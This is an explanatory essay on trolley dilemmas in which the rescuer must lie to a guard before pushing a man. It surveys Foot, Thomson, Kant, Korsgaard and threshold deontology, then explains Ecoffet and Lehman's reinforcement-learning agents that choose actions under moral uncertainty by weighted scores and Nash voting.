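# Lying or pushing to save more lives: how people and AI agents decide

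## The dilemmas and the ideas needed to follow them

Trolley problems are imagined emergencies in which someone can save several people only by doing something that kills another. Philosophers have argued over them since 1967, and psychologists and computer scientists have also used them to study how people and machines choose. In most versions the rescuer only has to do one thing, such as pull a lever, but in one version he must tell a lie first.

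A trolley with no working brakes is rolling towards X people who cannot get off the track in time. A man nearby is large enough that his body would stop the trolley, but a guard protects him. To push the man into the trolley's path, someone would first have to lie to the guard. If this person does nothing, the trolley hits the X people. If they lie and push, it hits the large man instead. If they lie but then cannot bring themselves to push, the trolley still hits the X people.

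Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) designed this guard case for a software agent that moves around a small grid, in the machine-learning paper *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. In their version, X ranges from 1 to 10. It doesn't give the wording of the lie, and it counts people harmed, while the philosophers' versions count deaths.

### Where the lever and the push come from

The philosopher Philippa Foot started the literature with a paper about abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967), which compares two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another; five men are working on the first track and one man on the second. In the second case, a mob holds five hostages and demands a culprit for a crime. Nobody knows who the real culprit is, and the judge can prevent the bloodshed only by framing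 an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one death would save five people. Yet Foot took it as plain that the driver should steer towards the one man, and that most of us would be appalled by the framing.

The judge's plan, like the guard case, needs a deception as well as a death. Foot suspected that the corruption of justice might explain the horror, so she replaced the judge with a private individual who kills an innocent person and passes him off as the criminal. She thought the idea was still horrifying. That version keeps the deception, which she does not discuss separately. But she expected much the same reaction to killing a man to make a life-saving serum from his body, which involves no deception, so the lie was probably a small part of what she thought people objected to.

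Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976). Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, a collection of essays he edited, traces the man on the footbridge to that paper and gives a reason for him: judges and surgeons have professional duties that muddy the comparison, and a person on a bridge has none. The versions most people now know are those of Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*. In the switch case the driver has fainted, and a bystander can divert the trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, which kills him. Thomson's own feeling was that the bystander may turn the trolley. Everybody to whom she had put the footbridge case told her that the push was impermissible. (This was an informal report; she ran no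 survey.)

The same number of people die in both cases, but the verdicts differ. Philosophers usually use "the trolley problem" to mean the problem of explaining that difference.

### Results and constraints

Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its results are. Utilitarians are consequentialists who measure results by happiness or well-being, counting everyone's equally. In the guard case, they think you should lie and push whenever X is greater than 1. To them, the lie matters only for its effects, such as the guard trusting nobody afterwards, and those effects are small compared with several lives.

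Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong for reasons other than their results. In Ecoffet and Lehman's loose contrast, a utilitarian might lie to save a life, while a deontologist with the rule "lying is wrong" might tell the truth even if someone dies as a result. A rule that holds even when breaking it would have better results is called a constraint. Thomson uses a metaphor that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took from the card game bridge, saying that rights "trump" utilities. If there is a constraint against killing innocent people, then saving five is not by itself enough to justify the push. Deontologists disagree about whether saving five thousand would be enough. Some allow no exceptions, as Kant famously did with lying, and others think a constraint no longer holds once the harm prevented reaches some threshold.

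Psychologists tend to call the answer that saves the greater number "utilitarian". The label describes only the choice, so a man who pushes because he dislikes the person on the bridge has still given the utilitarian answer. Lillehammer summarises an argument by the researchers Guy Kahane and Jim Everett that some answers given this label are only loosely related to what philosophers have meant by the word.

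### Doing harm and allowing it

Most deontologists think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Foot illustrated the difference in 1984 with two cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) retells. In the first, you are driving a jeep along a beach to rescue one person stranded by the rising tide when you notice five others you could reach instead. In the second, you can reach the five only by running over a man who is in the way. Foot thought that you may go to the five in the first case but not in the second. Going to the five would leave one person dead and five alive in both cases, but running the man over starts a fatal sequence of events, while leaving the stranded person to the tide lets a sequence you did not start continue.

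Her 1967 paper expresses the same idea in terms of duties. A negative duty is a duty not to injure people, and a positive duty is a duty to help them. The tram driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so his negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure someone to help others, and the duty to help is generally the weaker one.

Thomson's bystander case is a problem for Foot's principle. Unlike the driver, the bystander kills nobody if he does nothing. He lets five people die, but he would kill one by throwing the switch. Foot's principle therefore implies that he should not throw it, whereas Thomson thought it clear that he may. Lillehammer reports that she later changed her mind, though William FitzPatrick argues in the same volume that her original view was right. Anyone who accepts throwing the switch but rejects the push needs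 more than the distinction between doing and allowing harm, because both the bystander and the pusher do harm. Fiona Woollard, also writing in Lillehammer's volume, concludes that the distinction is sound but that deontologists need others too.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The best-known candidate is the doctrine of double effect. Under this principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it can be permissible to cause a death as a side effect of pursuing a good end, but it is generally wrong to cause an innocent person's death for the sake of that end. Traditional Catholic writers treat this prohibition as absolute. *Double Effect*, on the website The Information Philosopher, traces the doctrine back at least to Thomas Aquinas and lists four conditions: the end must be justified, the means must be justified, the agent must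 foresee the bad consequence without intending it, and the good must be in proportion to the bad.

"Intend" has a narrow sense here. In Foot's account, people directly intend their ends and whatever they aim at as a means to those ends. Jeremy Bentham used the term "oblique intention" for consequences that people foresee but don't aim at.

The bystander at the switch seems to meet all four conditions. His end is to save five people, his means is to turn the trolley, and the man on the other track is no part of the plan. Thomson tests this by imagining that the one person goes out of existence just before the agent acts. The bystander could still save the five, and no one would die. On the footbridge, nothing would stop the trolley if the large man were gone. He is the means of saving the five, so pushing him does not meet all four conditions.

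This fits the two cases neatly, but the doctrine has well-known difficulties.

The pusher might say that he intends only for a heavy body to block the track, and that he would be delighted if the man survived. Foot mocks this kind of defence by imagining a party of cavers whose fat leader is stuck in the only exit while the water rises. They have dynamite, and they plead that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot says supporters of the doctrine would reject this plea too, but they then need a rule for when an effect is so close to what someone aims at that it counts as part of the aim. She does not think such a rule is easy to find.

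She also had a counterexample. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, who cannot be moved. His death would clearly be a side effect and would help no one, yet going ahead still seems wrong. Thomson argues from the opposite direction with her loop variant, in which the side track curves back to join the main one, so the trolley would still reach the five if the one man's body did not stop it. Saving the five now depends on the trolley hitting him. Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference, and concluded that the bystander may still turn the trolley.

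In 1985 she proposed that one may redirect an existing threat from many people to fewer, as long as the means of redirecting it do not themselves violate a stringent right of the person who will die. Turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself violate anyone's rights, but toppling a man off a bridge does, even if he lands unhurt. She admitted that it was not clear to her why redirecting threats, and nothing else, should be exempt.

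### What the lie adds

Lying, on the usual definition, is asserting something one believes to be false in order to make the hearer believe it. A bystander who slips past a dozing guard without mentioning his plans withholds the truth but does not lie, because he asserts nothing. One can also mislead with true words, for example by telling the guard that somebody is calling for him, when somebody is, so that he will walk away. Many people think lying is worse than keeping quiet. This ranking somewhat resembles the one between doing and allowing, since a liar creates a false belief while someone who keeps quiet leaves the hearer as ignorant as before. The resemblance is imperfect because a person can also keep quiet in order to deceive. In the guard case itself, the bystander can reach the man only by lying, so the choice between lying and keeping quiet does not arise.

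Under the doctrine of double effect, the lie is part of the means. The agent intends the guard to hold a false belief, because the plan fails otherwise. The plan therefore needs a justification for the lie as well as for the push. The doctrine does not settle whether lying is wrong, which takes a separate constraint. The lie also wrongs the guard, who is a different person from the large man who dies.

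Thomson considered a similar case, in which the bystander can reach the switch only by crossing, without permission, land that belongs to the man on the side track, or can work it only with that man's nail file. Others told her that the bystander may obviously go ahead, and she more or less gave in, because these property rights are trivial. But her trespasser commits a small wrong on the way to an act she already thought permissible, whereas the liar in the guard case commits a small wrong (if it is small) on the way to a push, which everybody she asked about the footbridge case thought forbidden. Someone who refuses in the guard case may therefore be refusing to lie or refusing to kill, and we need the footbridge case, which has the push but no guard, to tell which.

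The cases also differ in whether the agent uses personal force. Psychologists use this term for harm that someone does directly with their own muscles, such as by pushing a person by hand or with a pole. In each case below, one person dies if the agent carries out the rescue.

| Case | Lie needed | Personal force | Victim used as a means | Number saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch case | No | No | No | Five |
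| Footbridge case | No | Yes | Yes | Five |
| Guard case | Yes, to the guard | Yes | Yes | X (from 1 to 10 in Ecoffet and Lehman's version) |

The switch and footbridge cases differ in two of these features, so a person who accepts one case and rejects the other could be reacting to either feature. Other variants separate the two. In the loop case, and in a footbridge case where a lever opens a trapdoor and drops the man onto the track, the victim serves as a means but the person deciding uses no personal force.

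### Judging, saying and doing

"May you push him?" is a question about what is permissible, and an answer to it is a judgement. Judgements come in several kinds. Thomson noticed that some people think the driver must turn his trolley, while others think he may but does not have to, and feel uneasy about his doing it. She also distinguished what is permissible from what is worse. Suppose a surgeon has poisoned five patients for their money, repents, and could now save them with the organs of a healthy visitor. If he lets them die, he will have killed five people, which is worse than killing one, but he still may not cut up the visitor.

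The answer to "Would you push him?" is a stated choice, which is partly a prediction of one's own behaviour. Someone may think pushing is permissible but know they could never do it, or think it wrong but expect to do it anyway if their daughter were on the track. These predictions may be wrong, or people may give the answer that sounds best.

What people do can differ from both what they judge to be right and what they say they would do, because it also depends on their nerve, their strength, how much time they have and how well they can lie to a guard's face. An observer also can't tell from an action alone why someone took it. A bystander who stands still may have decided that the push was wrong, or may have frozen. Questionnaires can easily collect judgements and stated choices, but to observe action, a researcher has to put people in a situation where they believe their actions will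 have real consequences, which is difficult to arrange when deaths are at stake. Ecoffet and Lehman's agent, by contrast, only acts, and any moral judgement involved lies in the scores that its designers attached to lying, pushing and letting the trolley run.

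## Arguments about whether numbers can justify a lie or a push

### Kant and the murderer at the door

Immanuel Kant thought that nobody may tell a lie, whatever it would prevent. In the guard case, his view would forbid the rescuer's lie before the question of pushing came up. *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (Kant, 1797) is a reply to the French writer Benjamin Constant, whose example was a murderer who comes to your door and asks whether the friend he is hunting is hiding inside. Constant argued that duties correspond to rights, so we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it. He held that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others, so we don't owe the murderer the truth and may lie to him.

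Kant argues that the duty to be truthful holds towards everyone. He rejects the idea of a right to the truth because, he says, truth is not a possession that we can grant to one person and refuse to another. He considers only cases where the speaker has to answer yes or no and cannot keep quiet.

Kant then defines a lie as an intentionally false declaration to another person. Lawyers added the condition that a lie must injure someone, but he thinks this is unnecessary because every lie injures mankind. He concedes that lying to the murderer does the murderer no wrong. But he argues that the liar does what he can to make declarations in general less credible, and that all rights founded on contract depend on credible declarations.

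Kant also argues that a liar can be blamed for consequences he could not foresee. Suppose you tell the murderer that your friend has gone out, and he really has slipped out without your noticing. The murderer leaves, meets him in the street and kills him. Kant holds that a court could justly make you answer for that death. If you had said that your friend was at home, as you believed, the neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house. If you tell the truth and your friend dies, Kant says you have harmed him but not wronged him. He calls that harm an accident, because you were not free to say anything else.

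Constant also suggested "middle principles" to adapt strict rules to real conditions. Kant accepts these as instructions for applying a rule but not as exceptions to it, because a rule with exceptions is no longer universal. In his view, someone who asks for time to consider possible exceptions before speaking is already a potential liar.

The argument about contracts is weak, because people could still trust contracts if everyone lied to murderers. *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (2025), a Cambridge University Press blog post, calls the argument "woefully inadequate" and adds that Kant took it from Michaelis, who had presented it at Göttingen in 1750. The argument about blame is circular. Strange coincidences can follow an honest answer as easily as a lie, and honesty is far more likely to get the friend killed. Kant can excuse the honest speaker only because he already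 assumes that truthfulness is an unconditional duty.

Timmermann, a Kant scholar, points out that Kant uses the duty not to lie as his prime example of a strict obligation throughout his work, not only in this essay.

### Korsgaard's reply from within Kant's ethics

Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, argues that a Kantian can lie to the murderer. Kant stated his basic moral principle, the categorical imperative, in several formulas that he believed were equivalent, but Korsgaard finds that they lead to different answers in this case.

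Under the Formula of Universal Law, you may act only on a principle that you could will everyone to follow. Korsgaard reads this as a practical test, which a principle fails if its method would stop working once everybody used it. Borrowing money on a false promise fails, because nobody would believe such promises any more. The lie to the murderer passes, because even if everyone lied to murderers, he would still believe you, thinking you don't know he is one. By hiding his purpose he has put himself in what she calls a "morally unprotected position". If he announces his purpose, this argument no longer works, and she thinks you may only refuse to answer, unless he forces an answer out of you. Alexander Pruss disagrees with her reading in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, arguing that the universal law formula does commit Kant to condemning the lie.

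The Formula of Humanity provides a clearer argument against the lie. It requires us to treat people always as ends and never merely as means. Korsgaard takes from Kant the test of whether the other person could possibly assent to what we are doing, regardless of whether they would mind. Suppose you ask me for a loan and falsely promise to repay it, and I know the promise is false but give you the money anyway. I have then given you a present, because nobody can knowingly accept a false promise. A lie deceives only while the hearer does not know it is a lie, so the hearer can never assent to it. Korsgaard says that physical coercion treats someone's person as a tool, and that lying treats their reason as one.

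She reconciles the two results with a two-level theory. The Formula of Humanity describes how to live among people who behave decently. When following it would make you a tool of evil, you may depart from it and treat it as a goal to work towards. The Formula of Universal Law still applies in the worst circumstances. A person of good character will therefore lie to the murderer, partly to help the friend and partly out of self-respect, because the murderer is trying to use her honesty for his own ends.

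This permission to lie depends on the murderer's methods and not on his aims, so, awkwardly, it could also cover lying to a philanthropist who poses as a survey-taker to find deserving people to give his money to. Korsgaard admits that her argument does not rule out lying to him to get the money, although she sees no good reason to do it.

Lying to the guard who protects the large man is much harder to justify than lying to the murderer at the door. The guard has deceived nobody and is not using anyone's honesty for evil, and nobody forces the rescuer to speak to him. The lie would also help to kill someone, whereas the lie to the murderer prevents a killing. If the guard can see the trolley, the lie fails Korsgaard's practical test, because he would not believe it if everyone lied to guards in such emergencies. If he cannot see the trolley, the lie might work even if everyone told it. But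 then his ignorance is not his fault, whereas the murderer created the situation he complains about.

One part of her account may still help the rescuer. She says that the Formula of Humanity also gives implausible answers in dealing with "the recalcitrance of nature", and a trolley with no brakes is at least similar. But she does not work out how far this point extends, and her conclusion allows departures from the ideal only in evil circumstances, so a Kantian can consistently lie to the murderer and refuse to lie to the guard.

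### The consequentialist case for the lie

Consequentialists can defend lying to the murderer by comparing the likely outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the friend dies nine times out of ten if you tell the truth and one time out of ten if you lie. Lying then saves 0.8 of a life on average. Kant's story about the friend in the street describes the one case in ten where the friend dies after the lie, and it doesn't justify telling the truth, which makes his death far more likely. The lie also hardly damages trust, since only the murderer is likely to trust you less.

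A consequentialist can also explain why lying usually seems wrong. Most lies save nobody, liars tend to underestimate the damage they do, and people who get used to lying do it too often. Some consequentialists therefore recommend following general rules that have good results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), by Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, gives the standard objection to this. Following a rule even when breaking it would clearly be better is rule worship, but if we break it in those cases, we are again judging each act by its results.

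The problem is that the reasoning that supports the lie at the door also supports killing a healthy patient for his organs, if this saves five others and has no further bad effects. Korsgaard takes up an objection by the philosopher Bernard Williams, that a person committed to the best outcome can never say "this is not the sort of thing I do". Consequentialists can reply that the five who die have no reason to admire anybody's integrity. But someone who wants to accept the lie and reject the push cannot justify both judgments by results alone, and has to explain why pushing is so much worse.

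### Why pushing seems so much worse than lying

The most obvious reason to think the push is worse than the lie is that it violates the man's rights over his own body. Many deontologists consider these rights especially strong, and the push destroys everything they protect by killing him. The guard loses only a true belief, which he can get back in a minute, along with an apology. This is a good reason to rank the push as worse, but it is partly about the size of the harm, which a consequentialist would count too. The deontologist adds that the man's body is his own, and that other people's needs do not give them a claim on it.

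A separate explanation is that it is wrong to use people as means. One version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Means Principle, holds that people have a right that others not use their bodies, labour or talents without consent. The pusher uses the large man's body, but it is less clear that the liar uses the guard. If the guard vanished, as the victim does in Thomson's test, the rescue would be easier. The guard is an obstacle, and the rescuer needs his false belief only to get past him. On this principle, the push violates the right and the lie probably doesn't, which fits the ranking well.

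Korsgaard's test of possible assent does not produce the same ranking, because the lie and the push both fail it and nothing in the test makes one failure worse. The guard cannot assent to a lie while it deceives him. Nor can the large man assent to being thrown off a bridge against his will, because if he knew the plan, could stop it and chose not to, he would be giving his life rather than having it taken. In a footnote, Korsgaard says that Kant thought lying in itself worse than coercion, because lying violates autonomy more directly. She suggests that kicking the murderer off the porch, if you can do it without seriously hurting him, is "cleaner" than lying to him. This does not make lying worse than killing, because she treats injury as a further wrong, distinct from coercion, and a fatal push involves both.

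The guard in the trolley case has not agreed in advance to be misled, and if he takes his job seriously he would presumably refuse. By contrast, a patient can tell his doctor not to reveal a fatal diagnosis, even if he later asks. Korsgaard replies that this patient has agreed to remain uninformed, since from then on he cannot be certain that the doctor's answer is true. A guard who had told his employers that they might sometimes mislead him would be in a similar position.

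Consent also raises a problem for people who oppose the push. The blog post *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* retells a case by Kacper Kowalczyk in which three people are inside suitcases, one on the bridge and two on the track, and nobody knows who is where. Each person has a one in three chance of dying if you push and a two in three chance if you don't. All three therefore have reason to want the push, even though it uses one person's body to save the other two. A deontologist can answer that having a reason to consent is not the same as consenting, and that in the ordinary footbridge case the man knows which position he is in. The first answer is hard to defend when everyone affected would ask you to push if they could speak.

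### The paradox of deontology

A constraint against killing is meant to hold even when breaking it would prevent more killings. In *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), Richard Yetter Chappell imagines five people, each about to murder a different victim. You can prevent all five murders, but only by killing a sixth person. It is odd that you should have to let five murders happen if murder is so terrible that you may not commit one, a problem known as the paradox of deontology.

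The footbridge case is slightly different because the five deaths would be accidental. But a constraint that forbids killing one person to prevent five murders is very unlikely to permit killing one to prevent five accidental deaths. The paradox is a bigger problem for a constraint against lying. If one lie to a swindler would stop him telling five lies to pensioners, it is difficult to see why anyone should refuse to tell it.

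Some deontologists reply that wrongs to different people do not add up. If five people are wronged, each suffers one wrong and nobody suffers all five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if wrongs do not add up, then neither do harms, so five deaths are no worse than one and the bystander in the switch case has no reason to turn the trolley. If the trolley were heading for the one, there would also be no reason not to turn it towards the five. Few deontologists accept these implications.

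A more popular reply is that constraints are agent-relative, meaning that each person's duty concerns his own acts. My duty is not to kill, even if killing one person would reduce the total number of killings. Parents have duties of this kind, since a father should look after his own child even if neglecting her would lead two other fathers to look after theirs. This reply removes the suspicion that constraints are incoherent. It answers the moral complaint less well, because critics find something narcissistic in avoiding wrongdoing oneself while the world gets much worse.

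Joseph Raz's idea of a protected reason might explain how a rule could prevail over opposing reasons without outweighing them. Such a rule gives a reason to act and also excludes some of the reasons against acting, much as a judge may have to disregard evidence that police obtained illegally, however convincing it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this idea needs much more defence. It is unclear, for instance, why a rule should be able to exclude the saving of five lives from consideration.

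Bruns (2021), in a doctoral thesis, separates two puzzles for deontologists. First, they have to find a value that minimising harm does not promote, or the constraint against harming one person to save more will look irrational. Second, they must explain why anyone should care about that value when more people are about to suffer severe harm. Bruns answers that our moral standing as beings whom others may not violate takes priority over what happens to us. On this view, the five people on the track have the same standing as the large man, and they keep it even if the trolley kills them.

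### Thresholds

Absolutists would keep to a moral rule however many people die as a result. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Most people find this hard to believe when enough lives are at stake. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, describes a series of nuclear devices that will kill everyone from Washington to Boston. The only way to disable them is to reach a detonator inside an innocent bystander, which will kill him. Someone who would never cut up a healthy patient to save five may well think they should kill the bystander.

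Michael Moore called himself a "threshold deontologist" in a 1989 article on torture. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) explains that, on this view, you may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but the same act becomes permissible or even mandatory if it would save enough people. In simple versions, one fixed threshold of disaster overrides every constraint. In sliding-scale versions, the threshold is higher for worse acts.

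The sliding scale suits the guard case, which requires two wrongs, one much worse than the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone sets the threshold at one life for lying and 1,000 for killing. In the table, the lie in the second column saves everyone on the track and harms nobody, for example by getting a railway worker to cut the power.

| People the act would save | Harmless lie alone | Push, with no guard | Lie to the guard, then push |
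|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| 10 | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| 999 | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1,000 | Permissible | Permissible | Depends on whether the wrongs add up |
| 1,001 | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

In Ecoffet and Lehman's version of the guard case, with at most ten people on the track, this person would behave exactly like an absolutist about killing.

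Alexander's main objection is that a threshold of 1,000 is as arbitrary as 900, 2,000 or any other number. A threshold also has the bizarre implication that endangering someone could make a killing permissible. Suppose that 999 people are on the track, so you may not push the man. If you dragged one more person onto the track, there would be 1,000 to save and you would be allowed to push the man, and the person you dragged there would survive with the rest.

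Korsgaard has a related worry about the everyday idea that we may break a rule when keeping it would have "very bad" consequences. The idea leaves us to decide how bad they must be, and she asks why slightly bad consequences don't justify breaking the rule if very bad ones do. Critics suspect that threshold deontology is consequentialism with extra weights. Someone who considered killing a person himself as bad as 1,000 deaths, and telling a lie himself as bad as one death, would agree with every settled entry in the table.

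Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, answers that thresholds belong to deontology itself, because deontologists already need an account of what to do when obligations conflict. On her view, the most stringent obligation prevails. That is the obligation not to kill until the threshold is reached, when the obligation to the people in danger becomes more stringent. This explains why there should be a threshold but not where it is.

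Perhaps nobody can say exactly where the threshold lies, just as nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald, even though some men are bald. This seems a fair reply to the demand for an exact number. It helps less with the case of the person dragged onto the track, because adding people one at a time can cross a vague threshold as well as a precise one. A threshold deontologist can add that it is wrong to endanger someone in order to get permission to kill, but she still has to decide what to do once someone has been endangered for that purpose.

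Johnson takes up another of Alexander's charges, that the victim becomes an "expendable resource" once enough lives are at stake. She distinguishes infringing a constraint, which means acting against it, from violating it, which means acting against it impermissibly. Past the threshold, the killer infringes the constraint without violating it, and she argues from how we expect him to feel that the constraint still applies to him. A rich woman who saves 10,000 people by giving away money she will hardly miss can be simply delighted. A man who saves the same net number by killing a bystander should be reluctant and should mourn the bystander afterwards, and we would worry about him if he were simply delighted. Johnson calls the fitting emotion tragic remorse. In her view, the man did what he should have done but still owes something to the person he killed. Her argument explains how a constraint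 can be overridden and still apply, but a consequentialist could accept the feelings and explain them differently, since people who kill without reluctance are dangerous.

### Whether the two wrongs add up

In the guard case, the lie wrongs the guard and the push wrongs the large man. The lie may also wrong the large man, because the guard protects him. If wrongs to different people can't be added together, the rescuer only has to save enough lives to meet the higher of the two thresholds. With the thresholds above, he may lie and push to save 1,000 people. If the wrongs do add up, he has to save 1,001.

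The number of lives needed to justify lying and pushing can exceed the number needed to justify pushing alone, but never by more than the number needed to justify the lie. For an ordinary lie this difference hardly matters, and someone who would push to save 1,000 people but would not lie and push to save them has unusual priorities. A worse deception would increase the difference. If the rescuer had to betray a friend's trust, and only saving 200 lives could justify that betrayal, the requirement would rise from 1,000 to 1,200. For Kant, no number of lives justifies a lie, so none could justify a plan that includes one.

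The lie cannot be justified separately from the push, even though lying has a low threshold and there are five people on the track. The lie by itself saves nobody. Its only justification is the rescue, which happens only through the push. If the push is wrong, the lie is a step in a wrongful killing, and the five lives do not count in its favour. If the push is permissible, there are almost certainly enough lives at stake to justify the lie too. A threshold deontologist's verdict on the lie therefore follows her verdict on the push, except in the narrow range where adding matters.

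The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which deontological prohibitions cover causing a death but not enabling someone else to cause it. If terrorists will otherwise kill a man's family, he may drive the terrorists to a place where they can shoot a policeman, but he may not shoot the policeman himself. On this view, good results could justify a lie that only enables another person to push, even though the push would still be wrong. Kant judged the liar more strictly in an example that Korsgaard retells. A servant obeys instructions and tells a visitor that his master is out. The master then sneaks off and commits a crime that the watchman sent to arrest him would have prevented, and Kant lays part of the blame on the servant.

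A rescuer might lie and then find that he cannot push. If he knew beforehand that he would freeze, no side has a reason to recommend the lie. If he was unsure, a consequentialist would multiply the lives at stake by the chance that he pushes. With five people on the track and a one in ten chance of a push, the lie saves a net 0.4 lives on average, which probably outweighs the harm of the lie. A deontologist who thinks the push is wrong would count the nine in ten chance of freezing in the plan's favor.

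## A trained agent that can switch the track, push a man or do nothing

Someone who is unsure whether deontologists or consequentialists are right still has to decide whether to push. Ecoffet and Lehman built software agents to act under this uncertainty. Each agent has a probability for each moral theory and a score for each outcome under every theory, and it needs a rule for choosing an action from these numbers. Ecoffet and Lehman compared several rules on trolley problems. With the same probabilities and scores, one rule can make the agent push a man while another makes it switch the track.

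### The grid and the scores

The agent can move up, down, left or right in a gridworld, a small board of square tiles. At each time step the trolley moves one tile to the right, towards X people on the track. In the classic version, which is the switch case, the agent can divert the trolley by standing on a switch tile when the trolley reaches the fork. The double version has two people on the side track and adds the large man from the footbridge case, whom the agent can push. In both versions the agent can also do nothing.

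The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward in total. Ecoffet and Lehman replace the single reward with one score for each moral theory. They call this score choice-worthiness, a term from the philosopher William MacAskill, and it rates an act together with its immediate outcome. These are the scores in the double version:

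| Theory | Push the large man | Switch, hitting two people | Do nothing, hitting X people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | -1 | -2 | -X |
| Deontology | -4 | -1 | 0 |

The utilitarian score is minus the number of people harmed. The deontological score counts only harm that the agent causes and treats the push as four times as bad as the switch, in keeping with the doctrine of double effect. In the classic version, switching scores -1 under both theories, while doing nothing scores -X under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology.

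Each theory also has a credence, the probability that the agent or its designer gives to that theory being right. The credences add up to 1. Ecoffet and Lehman let the designer choose them, perhaps after surveying the people the agent will affect.

At the start of each training episode, the program draws a new X at random from 1 to 10. X can be a fraction, so the agent sometimes trains with 3.7 people on the track. The program also varies the credences, and the agent can see both. A single trained agent learns what to do at every mixture of credences, so its designer can change the credences later without retraining it. Ecoffet and Lehman did one training run for each variant, and each run lasted 10 million time steps and took less than a day on one processor. They then ran the trained agent once for every combination of 300 credence splits and 300 values of X, and plotted which action it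 took.

### Adding the scores together

The simplest rule is to multiply each theory's score by its credence and add up the results. An agent that picks the action with the highest total is maximising expected choice-worthiness:

$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_i C_i \, W_i(s,a,s')$$

Here $s$ is the agent's situation, $a$ is its action and $s'$ is the situation that follows. $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$, and $W_i$ is that theory's score. The result, $R$, is an ordinary reward, so standard reinforcement learning can maximise it.

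People already make decisions this way when they are unsure about facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses Frank Jackson's example of Jill, a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death -100, A has an expected value of 90 and B and C each have 0. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug.

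Doing this for moral theories is a problem because they have no common unit. In the classic case, deontology's score of -1 for switching means only that switching is worse than doing nothing, and a score of -10 would express the same preference. Yet when Ecoffet and Lehman changed the -1 to -10 and trained the agent again, its choices changed a great deal. With five people on the track, the utilitarian credence needed to switch rises from 0.20 to 0.71 (author's arithmetic).

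A threshold deontologist's willingness to kill one person to save 1,000 shows how she weighs killing against saving lives within her own theory, but not how a wrong on her scale compares with a loss on a utilitarian's. Ecoffet and Lehman accept that a common scale may exist but be hard to find. They suggest that researchers could ask people for scores directly, or infer a scale from what people think an unsure agent should do. They built their rules for designers who have no such scale.

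### Voting with a fixed budget

Because the theories' scores have no common unit, Ecoffet and Lehman use a principle they call proportional say. A theory's influence should depend on its credence, not on the size of its scores. This suggests a vote, and their first voting rule is Nash voting.

Each theory has its own small neural network as its voter. Training rewards this network only for what its own theory scores highly. At every time step, each voter casts votes for or against each available action, and these votes use up a budget that has to last the whole episode. The program multiplies each voter's votes by the credence in its theory, adds up the results for each action and carries out the action with the highest total. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

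Ecoffet and Lehman's conference slides give a small example. One voter, whose theory has a credence of 20%, casts 1 for doing nothing and -2 for switching the track, which uses 3 of its remaining 3.5 points. The other, whose theory has a credence of 80%, casts -0.5 for doing nothing and 1 for switching, which uses 1.5 of its remaining 2.1 points. Weighted by credence, the votes add up to 0.2 - 0.4 = -0.2 for doing nothing and -0.4 + 0.8 = 0.4 for switching, so the agent switches. The voters have 0.5 and 0.6 points left for later steps.

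In this system, every theory has the same voting budget, and its votes are multiplied by its credence. Ecoffet and Lehman show that giving more credible theories bigger budgets instead can let an irrelevant distinction between theories reverse the decision. Suppose that casting a number of votes uses up the square of that number from a theory's budget. Deontology has a budget of 0.4 and can cast √0.4, or about 0.63 votes, for doing nothing. Utilitarianism has 0.6 and casts about 0.77 for switching, so the agent switches. If the designer then splits deontology into two versions that agree about trolleys, each with a credence of 0.2, the two versions together cast 2√0.2, or about 0.89 votes, and the agent does nothing.

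Changes of unit don't affect Nash voting, but it did badly in the classic case. The agent followed whichever theory had more credence, whatever the value of X. If deontology has 51% of the credence, the agent lets the trolley hit ten people rather than switch it toward one. Ecoffet and Lehman call this stakes insensitivity. They think that when X is very large, even a small credence in utilitarianism should justify switching. The insensitivity arises because each voter faces a single decision. A voter has nothing else to use its budget on, so it uses all of it, whether switching would mean one fewer death or nine fewer.

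The flaw is smaller when voters can save some of their budget for a later decision. In another experiment, each episode contained two trolley problems in a row, with a new X in the second but no new budget. The agent's choice in the first problem depended somewhat on how many people were on the track, because a voter could save its budget when little was at stake. Most real agents make many decisions, so this is a partial defence of Nash voting. But it also makes the agent's decision about one trolley depend on how many more trolleys it expects.

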